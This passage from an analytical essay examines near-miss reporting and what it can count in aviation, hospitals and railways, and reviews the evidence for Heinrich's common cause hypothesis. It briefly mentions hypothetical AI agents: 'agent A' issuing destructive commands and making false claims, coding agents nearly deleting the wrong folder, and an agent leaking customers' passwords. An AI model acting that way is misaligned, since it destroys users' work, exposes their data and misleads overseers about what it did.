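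NASA's own totals show a bigger jump. ASRS recorded 16,384 incidents for 1988 and 24,953 for 1989, an increase of 52%, and the annual figure then stayed between about 24,000 and 28,000 until 1994. A change in how people reported, or in how NASA processed the reports, is a much more likely explanation than a sudden and lasting rise in danger. Even specialists can make the inference the FAA warns against. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Research Identifies Common Errors* (1993) treated ASRS reports as confirmation that altitude deviations were increasing.

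Britain had a similar rise in reports of altitude deviations, which are called "level busts" there. Learmount, reporting for FlightGlobal, describes how the reports climbed for three years, dipped in 1993 and climbed again after the air traffic control provider, NATS, relaunched its reporting scheme in 1994. Ian Linton, a manager at NATS, thought growing confidence in the scheme explained more of the rise than any change in how often pilots missed their altitudes. He also said data shared between NATS and a few airlines suggested that the true number of level busts might be up to three times the number reported.

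The reporting probability may therefore be as low as one in three. Linton could estimate it only because he had a second source to compare with the reports. The estimate is also likely to be too high for the industry as a whole, since airlines that volunteer their data are probably better than average at reporting.

### Asking a random sample of pilots

NASA once tried to build a second data source covering the whole United States. In 1997 a White House commission set the goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by 80 percent within ten years. The US National Research Council explains in *Measures of Aviation Safety and Sources of Data* (2009) that fatal accidents on the major airlines are so rare that their rate may not show in time whether a new safety measure is working. Analysts therefore wanted to count events that happen more often.

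NASA responded with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a survey that it began to develop the same year. Interviewers would telephone randomly chosen pilots and ask how much they had flown recently and how many times each event on a long list had happened to them. Unlike a reporting system, the survey would ask about near misses even when a pilot would never bother to file a report. It would also include pilots with nothing to report, so their uneventful flights would count in the denominator when calculating how often events happen.

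The National Research Council, in *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, sets out the calculation. For one type of event in one period:

**estimated event rate = d ÷ m**

Here *d* is the number of events that the sampled pilots reported, and *m* is the number of flight legs (single flights from take-off to landing) or flight hours they flew. Legs are the better denominator for events that happen near airports, and hours are better for events that can happen at any point in a flight. If the sampled pilots reported 12 landings on an occupied runway in 400,000 legs (invented numbers), the estimate would be 3 per 100,000 legs.

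The formula has no term for the reporting probability, since the interviewers ask everyone in the sample the question. But pilots can refuse to take part, forget events or misjudge how recent they were. The sample also has to represent flights, not only pilots. A long-haul flight with four pilots is twice as likely to enter the sample as a short one with two, so a simple ratio gives long-haul flying too much weight. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many pilots were on each flight.

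According to GAO, NASA's contractor, Battelle, studied how pilots organise their memories of flights and grouped the survey questions to match, partly by cause and partly by phase of flight. A trial with about 600 pilots began in late 1999. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each, 70% of pilots responded, and nearly 5% of the questions were left blank. Telephone interviews cost $85 each, but 81% of pilots responded and no questions were left blank, so NASA chose telephone interviews.

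NASA had more trouble deciding how far back to ask. A longer period catches more rare events, but pilots forget more. In one experiment, five pilots wrote down from memory every take-off and landing of the past four weeks, then filled in the same calendar at home from their logbooks. Based on the results, the survey's methodologist recommended asking about only one week. But a one-week period would have required a much larger sample, and a pilot is less likely to forget an engine failure than a routine landing. The trial tested periods from one week to six months and did not settle the question. NASA started the full survey in March 2001 anyway, kept experimenting for most of a year, and then chose 60 days.

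Interviewers had completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots when the survey stopped in December 2004. NASA wanted to detect, with 95% confidence, a 20% change in a rate from one year to the next. Suppose the sample contains *n* events in the first year and 1.2*n* in the second, with the same amount of flying. If the events are independent, chance gives the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of about √(2.2*n*). A rise of 0.2*n* is detectable at 95% confidence only when *n* is above roughly 200. With 8,000 interviews a year, that requires at least one event for every 40 interviews.

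Many near misses are rarer than that. Battelle estimated that 8,000 interviews a year would be enough for only about half of the core questions, and about 7,000 were completed in most years. A statistician who had worked with the team told GAO that detecting a change in very rare events, such as complete engine failure, would take about 40,000 pilots. A survey can therefore track common near misses, but changes in the rare ones that people worry about most would be hard to detect.

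### Four pilots and 363 landings

NASA later hired the National Research Council to review the survey, and the council's committee found answers that could not be true. In the survey, 161 pilots reported accidentally landing without clearance at an airport with a working control tower, for a total of 541 landings. Four of those pilots accounted for 363 of the landings, with answers of 10, 20, 30 and 303. The pilot whose answer was recorded as 303 had flown fewer than 14 legs in the period covered.

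Leaving out those four pilots would cut the count to 178, so the estimated rate changes by a factor of three depending on whether an analyst accepts their reports. The problem was worse for other questions. For example, 11 pilots supplied 338 of the 350 reported cases of running off the side of a runway. The denominator, the number of flights, also had errors. Some pilots claimed over 300 legs in 60 days, an average of more than five flights a day with no days off.

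Either the pilots gave wrong answers or somebody typed them in wrongly. A simple automatic check during the call would have caught the worst cases. NASA's invitation letter suggested that pilots keep their logbooks at hand, but the committee found no record of whether the pilots used them.

Errors like these do not average out when the event is rare. Almost every pilot correctly answers zero, and nobody can report fewer than zero events to offset a pilot who wrongly reports 30.

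Even when pilots answered honestly, the results were hard to interpret. In *Analysis of NAOMS Questionnaires*, the National Research Council points out that the survey asked about "commercial" flying, which pilots could take to include air taxis and corporate jets as well as airlines. Some respondents had flown only Learjets or Gulfstreams. From 1989 to 2008, the fatal accident rate per flight hour was more than 33 times higher in the category that includes air taxis than on scheduled airlines. Over those years, airline flying grew by 77% while flying in the other category shrank by 25%. If near-miss rates differ in the same way, the overall rate in the survey could have fallen simply because more of the flying was on airlines.

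Pilots also could not know the answers to some questions. If an engine's control computer fails, the pilot may see what looks like an engine failure even though the engine itself is sound. The NAOMS team found that pilots reported more engine failures than the FAA did and inferred that the FAA was under-reporting them, a claim the press repeated. The committee thought the pilots' broader definition of engine failure would almost certainly have produced a higher count whether or not the FAA was under-reporting.

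The sample was not representative either, partly because NASA was trying to earn pilots' trust. GAO puts the number of airline pilots at about 100,000. The best list of them was the FAA's full register, but starting in 2000, pilots could remove their names from the public version. The main pilots' union had circulated a form letter to help them do it. NASA chose not to ask for the full register because it wanted to stay independent of the regulator and respect the wishes of pilots who had opted out. It then filtered the public list for pilots with certain qualifications, which left about 37,000. These pilots tended to be captains and to fly the largest aircraft for the largest airlines.

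The interviewers also avoided asking for the date of an event or the aircraft involved, in case pilots feared being identified. As a result, analysts can neither tell whether two pilots were describing the same event nor calculate separate rates for each type of aircraft a pilot had flown. Independence and confidentiality help ASRS, but they made the survey somewhat less accurate.

### Two verdicts and a dispute over the data

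The National Research Council advised against using the public NAOMS data to identify trends across the aviation system. GAO called the project "a successful proof of concept" and said its limitations were "not insurmountable", although a new survey would need better sampling and an analysis plan written alongside the questions.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the committee was advising on a flawed and heavily edited set of answers, while GAO was mainly judging whether the method could work. GAO also noted that nobody had established how accurate the survey's rates and trends were. NASA had therefore shown that thousands of pilots would answer detailed questions about their own near misses, but not that dividing the near misses they reported by the flights they made gave an accurate rate.

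Trends might have been more reliable than rates, and the NAOMS team's preliminary analysis suggested that several were consistent over time. But a trend is reliable only if the survey's biases stay constant, and the National Research Council doubted that all of them had. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 came six months into the survey and may have abruptly changed how pilots judged what they saw.

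A better analysis might have settled some of this, but NASA never completed one. It had expected the FAA to be a main user of the results, but the FAA doubted that a survey could produce reliable rates, and in 2003 it asked for extensive changes to the questions. NASA refused most of them because new questions would have disrupted the trend data. It also convened working groups of aviation experts to assess the results, but never gave them the raw data and disbanded them before they reached agreement. In January 2007 it passed an online version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, which never fully implemented it.

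The survey became widely known only after NASA refused an Associated Press reporter's Freedom of Information Act request for the data. A U.S. House committee held hearings in October 2007, and NASA then released edited versions. To protect pilots' identities, it grouped the answers by year, which hid seasonal patterns and the short-term effects of new procedures. Even the National Research Council's committee worked only from the edited data.

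NASA told GAO in 2009 that it was still concerned about the confidentiality of the pilots surveyed. GAO shared the concern but replied that other agencies had found ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers. If NASA had arranged something similar in 2004, outside statisticians might have found the 303 landings while there was still time to fix the questionnaire.

### What recorders and observers can count

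Aircraft already record much of what NAOMS asked pilots to remember. In the mid-to-late 1990s, several American airlines began Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes, which copy data from flight recorders after routine flights and use software to search for events such as an approach flown too fast. The National Research Council notes that these data can cover every flight by every properly equipped aircraft. An airline can therefore calculate the share of approaches flown too fast without relying on pilots to notice, remember or report them.

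Recorders are also better at measuring how serious an event was. The FAA observes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

But a recorder captures only what its sensors measure, so it misses what the crew was trying to do. NASA published a report from the crew of flight 522, which was sharing the airspace with flight 552 of the same airline. A controller told 522 to descend to 4,000 feet, but he had meant the instruction for 552. The crew of 552 was expecting it and answered at the same moment as the crew of 522, so the two transmissions blocked each other. The crew of 522 descended as told, then saw another aircraft straight ahead on their collision-avoidance display, 2,000 feet below them.

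The recorder on flight 522 would presumably have shown a normal descent. Radar data might have shown that two aircraft were converging, but not why. The captain explained why in his report, and also complained that his company did not work very hard at keeping similar flight numbers apart. The airline could act on that complaint without knowing how often such mix-ups happen, but it would need at least a rough idea of the rate to decide whether renumbering its flights should come before other fixes.

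Cockpit observers can provide some of the information that voluntary reports leave out. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer takes the spare seat on ordinary flights and notes the hazards the crew meets, the errors they make and how they catch them. The airline knows how many flights it observed, so it can calculate errors per flight, including errors that the pilots never noticed and no sensor would detect. However, pilots may be more careful when someone is watching. An airline can also observe only a small share of its flights, so an audit will almost certainly miss an error that happens once in 50,000 flights.

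The recorder programmes also have incomplete coverage. In 2009 most private aircraft had no suitable recorder, and some operators that had recorders could not afford to analyse the data. These gaps bias a national rate towards larger operators, because the missing ones tend to be small and have fewer resources.

### When the numbers already exist

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then examined existing data and found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport thousands of times in the preceding few years. Traffic figures provided the denominator needed to calculate a rate. These data were available without voluntary reports from pilots, so the weaknesses of voluntary reporting do not explain why the FAA left the helicopter route in place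 until after the collision.

People can't infer how likely an accident is from a high rate of near misses alone, which may make them more willing to tolerate that rate. The National Research Council cautioned in 2009 that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. Someone still has to judge how close is too close, and needs the authority and the will to shut a route.

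According to AVweb, a 2026 Senate hearing took place days after a Delta flight broke off its landing at Boston as an American Airlines flight took off from an intersecting runway. Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked the witnesses whether the formal data on near misses gave a complete picture. Chris Sununu, who heads the trade association Airlines for America, said that the data were "absolutely there" but that the public heard of only some near misses, and that there were "hundreds of them every single day".

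AVweb's account of the hearing gives no definition or source for that number, so it would be unwise to calculate a rate from it. Counts of close approaches depend heavily on the distance that qualifies as close. Sununu's broader claim is plausible, since airlines hold recorder data and internal reports that outsiders never see. The claim also suggests that limited access to the data is part of the problem.

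Todd Hauptli, of the American Association of Airport Executives, told the same hearing that airports did not get all the information they wanted from pilots and controllers. Airports can respond to such information by moving a sign, retraining their drivers or changing a confusing marking. But many American airports are public bodies subject to open-records laws, so people hesitate to send them safety reports that a newspaper could later obtain. His association wants Congress to bar airports from disclosing most of this information. That might persuade more people to share reports with airports, but the public would know even less about how often aircraft nearly collide.

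## What did near-miss reporting achieve in hospitals and on railways?

Linton could estimate how many level busts went unreported because he had other data to compare with the reports. Hospitals have such data for every patient, because staff keep a medical record of each stay whether or not anything goes wrong. Reviewers can search a sample of these records for harm and then check how much of it staff reported. In the two studies that checked staff reports this way, staff had reported about 1% and 14% of the harm found. On the railways, evaluators asked whether accidents fell after reporting began. Accidents fell at some sites, but it is much harder to show that the reports were the reason.

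The hospital studies counted harm rather than near misses. Hospital reporting systems accept both, but a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time may leave no trace in the patient's record, so a search of records would miss it. Staff may report an even smaller share of near misses than of harm. The reports also went to the hospitals' own staff rather than to an outside body like NASA, so these studies do not directly test aviation's model.

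### Four reports out of 393

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patients, a random sample of adults admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was voluntary reports from staff. The second was software that searches for signs of harm in the diagnosis codes hospitals record at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search a patient's record for "triggers" such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. Reviewers look more closely when they find a trigger, and a doctor has to confirm any harm.

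The trigger tool found 354 harmful events, the software found 35, and staff had reported 4. Classen and colleagues give the combined total as 393, which is the exact sum of the three counts, so either no two methods found the same event or the team counted some events twice. In either case, staff had reported about 1% of the harmful events found. At one hospital, the team also checked each method against a fuller review of everything known about the patients. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, and voluntary reports identified none of them.

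Half of the study's ten authors worked at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which had developed the trigger tool. The study also defined harm broadly, counting any unintended injury that medical care contributed to and that needed extra monitoring or treatment, even if no one could have prevented it. A nurse might reasonably not think to report a known side effect of a necessary drug. But the team chose hospitals for their well-established safety programmes, so reporting at an average hospital might be no better.

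The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar test on a national sample. It randomly chose 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a first screening, doctors reviewed 420 cases and found 302 harmful events. For its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each event, and requested documents as proof. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40, which gives a national estimate of 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). The true share could be a little higher, because about two years had passed and hospitals may have lost track of some reports.

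Staff were no more likely to report serious harm. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. The FAA believes that people in aviation are more likely to report what they consider serious, but hospital staff apparently did not see many of these events as something to report.

### Falls and fluid overload

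The reports also gave a misleading picture of which kinds of harm were common. HHS OIG broke down the 293 events by type, and some of the larger or more striking groups were these:

| Type of harm | Events found in records | Events that staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion caused by medication | 29 | 7 |
| Less severe pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Low blood sugar caused by medication | 17 | 2 |
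| Bleeding caused by medication | 15 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| Inability to urinate after a procedure | 8 | 0 |

A manager who read only the reports would see five falls and no cases of fluid overload. In the records, fluid overload was almost five times as common as falls. Five falls is a very small sample, but chance would hardly ever produce so large a difference. Exposure data would not correct this bias, just as it would not for the invented agent A's destructive commands and false claims.

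This is partly because nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports, although most of the systems were also open to doctors and therapists, and some to patients and their families. In 24 cases, staff noticed the harm while looking after the patient. The other 16 came from routine checks, such as skin assessments for patients at risk of pressure ulcers. So the reports lean towards harm that a nurse can see at the bedside or that a scheduled check is designed to find. Falls happen at a definite moment, and hospitals actively try to prevent them. Harm that builds up over days or appears after the patient has gone home is much easier to miss.

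Of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed, 22 said that under-reporting made their measurements of harm inaccurate. They worried that this could steer resources towards preventing falls and away from complications such as blood clots.

HHS OIG also asked hospitals why staff had not reported each missing event. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had seen nothing reportable, for example because there was no obvious error, the event was an expected side effect, or the complication was so common that staff had grown used to it. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Even if staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have captured only 38% of events.

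The managers' reasons did not include fear of punishment, but these were guesses made about two years after the events, and managers may not have known whether their staff were afraid. If the guesses were roughly right, a promise of confidentiality would not have produced most of the missing reports, because staff did not think there was anything to report. None of the 34 hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report, and HHS OIG recommended that two federal agencies draw one up.

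### Why the 2025 figure is higher

The inspector general later repeated the study with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals missed about half of the harm, compared with 86% in the earlier study.

The large increase does not show that staff had become more willing to report, because the two figures measure different things. The new study checked whether hospitals had captured the harm in "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", while the old one checked only incident reporting. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had most often spotted the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or by monitoring patients in real time (40%).

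Of the 266 events that hospitals answered for, they had definitely captured 94, or about 35%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, so the other half cannot all be counted as captured. The inspector general's own staff seem to disagree about the trend. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, writes that the new figure suggests improvement, whereas HHS OIG's web page *Adverse Events* describes the results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier.

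Hospitals failed to report most events even when reporting was compulsory. Of the 94 captured events, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported 5. In the 2008 sample, hospitals reported 3 of the 35 events that state rules covered. Maxwell thinks confusion about the rules probably contributed. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

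### What hospitals did with the reports

Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported in the 2008 sample, and 5 of the 40 led to a change in policy or practice. Hospitals did not investigate the remaining 12 because they considered them isolated and unlikely to happen again. But if staff report only about one event in seven, some of those 12 may have looked isolated only because nobody had reported similar events.

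Many reports also contained little about causes. Of the 19 complete reports HHS OIG obtained, only 10 covered factors that had contributed to the harm, which several administrators called the most useful information. Staff logged one report five minutes after a patient got up alone to go to the bathroom and fell. They had already rated her as being at high risk of falling, and they described her on the form as forgetful, but the entry for contributing factors is "N/A". Nearly half of the administrators said that reports often needed further investigation to be meaningful. ASRS analysts do some of that investigation when they phone pilots, so we can't assume that other systems' reports will reveal causes as well as ASRS reports do.

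There is little sign that patients became safer overall. According to Maxwell, hospital care harmed 27% of Medicare patients in the 2008 sample and 25% in the 2018 sample. Each sample had fewer than 800 patients, so chance could easily explain the difference. Even a bigger fall would not have shown that reporting worked, because all 189 hospitals in the first study already had a reporting system, which left no group without one for comparison. Harm might have risen without the reports, since hospital patients may have become older or sicker, but we can't tell from these figures.

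The United States also has a national network of Patient Safety Organizations, established under a 2005 law. They collect legally protected reports from hospitals, analyse them together and send back recommendations. They are probably American hospitals' closest equivalent to ASRS. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme "has fallen short" in helping hospitals learn and improve on a national scale.

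### How American railways adapted the aviation model

The railways copied aviation in having a neutral body receive reports, but they involved employers much more directly. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) is a partnership between NASA, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, and the railway companies and unions that choose to join. "Close call" is the railways' term for a near miss or an unsafe condition.

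Suppose a train driver notices she is speeding and slows down before anything happens. She reports it to NASA, which removes identifying details from her account, as it does with pilots' reports. The account goes to a peer review team at her railway, with members from the union, management and the FRA. The team looks for root causes and recommends corrective actions, such as a new procedure or a clearer sign. The railway's managers decide whether to carry them out.

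A railway worker who reports to C3RS has broader protection than a pilot who reports to ASRS. According to NASA, an agreement between the railway and the FRA protects the worker from action by her employer, as well as from fines and action against her certificate. All C3RS reports go straight to NASA, whereas airlines forward most ASRS reports.

C3RS is small and apparently expensive for its size. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year, compared with up to 126,000 from aviation. It estimates that processing costs around $3 million a year for each system, or about $750 per railway report and $24 per aviation report. The peer review teams' time would add to that.

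In August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 American railways took part in C3RS, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). The participants GAO interviewed thought C3RS had given them more safety information and a better safety culture. But accounts of its successes were shared mostly among participants, so other railways had less chance to learn from them.

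### Fewer derailments, for whatever reason

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2008) gives a fairly clear reason for trying C3RS. The accident rate had fallen sharply until 1985 and then stayed level. The agency assumed that better technology and processes were reaching their limits and that further progress would have to come from understanding human error.

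Four pilot sites, on parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, tested confidential near-miss reporting. In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) followed the sites for about twelve years. They used the near-miss reports, records of corrective actions, interviews, the companies' accident data, and a survey comparing workers' views of safety at the start and end.

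Derailments fell at three of the four sites and injuries at one. Disciplinary hearings fell at two, and safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. At another, derailments fell by 30% and injuries by 18% during periods when people used the system heavily.

The derailment figures are the best evidence in either industry that confidential reporting might prevent accidents. Derailments are hard to hide, so counting them depends much less on people's willingness to report than counting close calls does. One would also expect the link with heavy use at the second site if the system worked.

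However, managers may also pay more attention to safety in general during periods of heavy use, and that could reduce derailments by itself. Over twelve years, a site could also have acquired new equipment, rules or managers. The 41% fall covers only derailments attributed to human error, so a change in how the railway assigned causes might have contributed. Ranney and colleagues are fairly careful about causation in their abstract, which describes improvements "in the presence of C3RS". But the FRA sponsored the evaluation, and one of the five authors worked there.

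The other results are weaker. Fewer disciplinary hearings may only mean that C3RS protected workers from discipline, as intended. The improvement in safety culture was measured by survey, and workers who had spent years in a programme meant to improve it may have answered more favourably without behaving any differently.

It is also hard to credit the reports alone, because C3RS combined confidential reporting with joint problem-solving by labour and management, as the Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) explains. If C3RS did prevent derailments, their regular meetings may have mattered as much as the reports. A company that copied the reporting form without the peer review team could not expect the same result.

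A second evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), sorted the corrective actions that railways had taken in response to the reports. It classed 43.5% as administrative or organisational, 27.2% as symbolic (a category that presumably includes signs and warnings), 15.5% as engineering and 13.8% as behavioural. Only the engineering actions changed the physical equipment or track. New rules and signs can help, but they depend on people noticing and following them, and the original problem was often that someone had failed to do so.

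The FRA also gave Multer and colleagues a comparison of accidents at participating and non-participating railways. Such a comparison can rule out the effects of industry-wide changes. But railways volunteer for C3RS, and those that do may already have better managers or better relations with their unions. A more convincing test would introduce the system at some sites before others, in random order, and compare their accidents per mile travelled.

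Multer and colleagues found several practical weaknesses too. Reports often lacked detail and took a long time to process, and peer review teams had trouble analysing events and tracking corrective actions. Confidentiality was a concern at smaller railways, probably because colleagues can guess who was driving a particular train even after NASA has removed the name. Some managers did not treat the programme as their responsibility. Metro-North, a passenger railway in the New York area, did better after creating a post to run the programme.

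The Federal Railroad Administration has since evaluated another pilot, at one of the country's largest freight railways. Its *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) was meant to document how the pilot was going and suggest improvements, not to test whether reporting prevents accidents.

### Are more reports good news?

A rise in hospital reports may reflect more danger or more willingness to report, the same problem Linton faced with level busts. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators told HHS OIG that their data were sometimes difficult to interpret, for reasons such as this. A manager who wants to look good by cutting the number of reports can do so by making staff afraid to file them. Rewarding a high number is not much better, since staff could report trivial events.

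Reviewing a sample of records can separate the two explanations. Suppose a hospital receives 140 reports of harm one year and 280 the next. If the review shows that staff reported 14% of harmful events in the first year and 28% in the second, there were about 1,000 events in each year and only the reporting rate changed. The review has to be large, because even with 293 events, the inspector general's confidence interval for the reporting rate ran from 10% to 18%. At those rates, 140 reports could correspond to anywhere from about 780 to 1,400 events.

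Defenders of voluntary reporting can reply that it does not need to be complete, because its main purpose is to find hazards. The hospital administrators took roughly this view. They knew that staff reported only some of the harm, but they relied on the reports because the people involved could describe events in more detail than other sources could.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. If a hazard harms 20 patients a year and each case independently has a 14% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. If each case has only a 1% chance, that falls to about 18%. Rarer hazards are also more likely to go unreported. With one case a year and a 14% chance of a report, the hospital would wait about seven years on average for the first one.

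So incomplete reporting is good enough for fairly common hazards that staff recognise. It fails when staff do not recognise a hazard, because the chance of one case being reported is then not independent of the chance for the others. If a ward regards fluid overload as a normal complication, its staff may well report none of their cases, however many there are. No hospital in the 2008 sample had a report of any of the 24 cases, and the inspector general found them only because reviewers checked the patients' records.

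## Do near misses have the same causes as serious accidents?

Near-miss reports can help prevent serious accidents only to the extent that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. If they do, near misses are a better sample than news stories, because they happen far more often and the people involved can usually explain what went wrong. If they don't, a company could fix every problem its staff report without reducing the risk of the accident it most wants to prevent. For example, it might read a thousand reports of coding agents that nearly deleted the wrong folder and learn nothing about how an agent could leak customers' passwords.

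The common cause hypothesis in safety research is that near misses have the same causes as serious accidents. The evidence for it is rather thin, considering how many reporting systems depend on it. The most detailed test, on a British railway, partially supported it. Near misses that could easily have ended badly are probably a better guide to serious accidents than minor mishaps in general.

### Heinrich's 300, 29 and 1

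The hypothesis goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who had a background in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

Heinrich concluded that the best clues to the causes of accidents lie in the many minor cases. He also wrote that the main causes of no-injury accidents are usually "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". Many safety managers went further and assumed that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in the same proportion.

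Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio against his data. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for the original research. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed what the ratio described between editions, without explaining why. In 1931 he wrote that all 330 accidents had "the same cause". In the second edition he described them as accidents "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person.

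In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, Heinrich wrote that the ratio came from a study of over 5,000 cases. If 300 of every 330 accidents caused no injury, he would have needed records of more than 4,500 such accidents. Manuele doubts that those records existed, because companies rarely kept files on accidents without injuries.

The ratio also can't apply to every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. He would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury according to Heinrich's figures.

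Heinrich also used "major injury" to mean any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and he noted that most of these cases were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. So even a correct ratio would be a poor guide to fatal accidents, and it gives an AI company no reason to expect one catastrophe for every 300 near misses.

### Two claims that people confuse

In a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) argues that both supporters and critics of Heinrich have confused the claim that minor and serious accidents occur in a fixed ratio with the claim that they have the same causes. Either claim could be true without the other.

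Suppose a train driver misreads a red signal and passes it. At one signal, the track layout keeps other trains out of the way, so there is no collision. At another signal, the train hits one that is crossing. The driver's mistake may have the same causes in both places, such as fatigue or a badly placed signal. The ratio of near misses to collisions can still differ between the two places, because it depends on the track layout and the traffic.

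Manuele has good evidence against a fixed ratio of minor to serious injuries. He compares American workers' compensation claims in 1999 and 2003, adjusted for inflation. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. Claims between $10,000 and $50,000 fell only about a third as much, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. But minor and serious injuries might still have shared causes, if companies had removed those causes mainly where they did little damage.

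The 1980 fifth edition of Heinrich's book rejected the idea that minor and serious injuries have the same causes. It cited figures showing that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Wright objects to a similar comparison in another study because "handling materials" describes what someone was doing and doesn't explain why it went wrong.

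She is right about that, but the difference still matters when deciding which reports to study. A factory that studied only its minor injuries would learn very little about electrical hazards, whatever the underlying causes. Near-miss reports might fill that gap, because an electrician who almost touches a live wire can report it even though there is no injury to record.

### A test on one British railway

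To test for common causes directly, a researcher has to identify the causes of each event and compare them across levels of harm. Wright did this with 240 events involving train drivers at one British railway company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused only damage, and 198 were near misses.

The events came from formal inquiries by panels of managers, shorter investigations of signals passed at red, and confidential reports from drivers. Wright interviewed the drivers who had filed confidential reports. She left out events caused by the public, such as vandalism.

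She then read each case, drew a tree of what had led to what, and labelled the causes using a list of 21 types. These ranged from immediate causes, such as a lapse of attention, to remote ones, such as poor procedures or equipment design. An event could have several causes, and she assigned 750 labels in all. To check the labelling, two people independently coded 14 events and agreed on 78% of the labels.

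Formal inquiries dig deeper than the other methods and so tend to find more causes. Wright therefore compared proportions, asking, for example, what share of the labels in each group concerned training. When she sorted the causes into four broad categories, she found no significant differences between the groups. Of the 21 individual causes, three differed significantly, and all three made up a larger share in the events with deaths or injuries:

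| Cause | Share of labels, death or injury | Share of labels, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 17% | 7% |
| Errors in reasoning or knowledge | 10% | 2% |
| Training | 8% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 35% | 10% |

Wright concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the common cause hypothesis. That seems fair, but the count of three causes out of 21 understates the difference. Those three causes made up about a third of the labels in the most serious events and only a tenth in the near misses. A railway that set its priorities by near misses alone would probably spend too little on training and procedures.

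How the company investigated events could explain some of this gap. All 17 events with deaths or injuries had gone to a formal inquiry, while 106 of the 198 near misses came from drivers' confidential reports. Wright suggests that managers tend to look for problems with training and procedures, and that people often fail to notice their own errors of reasoning. Using proportions corrects for an investigator who finds more causes of every kind, but not for one who looks harder for particular kinds. Comparing only events that had gone to a formal inquiry would have been fairer, but just 11 near misses had gone to one.

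The other results also don't prove that the causes were the same. The most serious group had only 17 events, so the tests could easily have missed real differences. Wright also used a stricter threshold for significance because she was making many comparisons, which is standard practice but makes differences harder to detect. Two of the four broad categories would have differed at the usual 5% level without that correction. The tests also treated the labels as independent, although several often came from the same event.

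*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one British company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) reported support for the hypothesis from Dutch data on trains that had passed red signals. These results are encouraging for railways, but they are weak evidence about industries where the technology and the possible accidents are very different.

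Comparing causes one at a time can also miss how they combine. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, state the hypothesis as near misses and accidents having similar networks of factors. A tired driver and a badly placed signal may each appear in many near misses but cause a collision only when they occur together. A researcher could then find the same causes in the same proportions in near misses and collisions, yet miss the combination that caused the collisions.

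### Are fatal accidents different?

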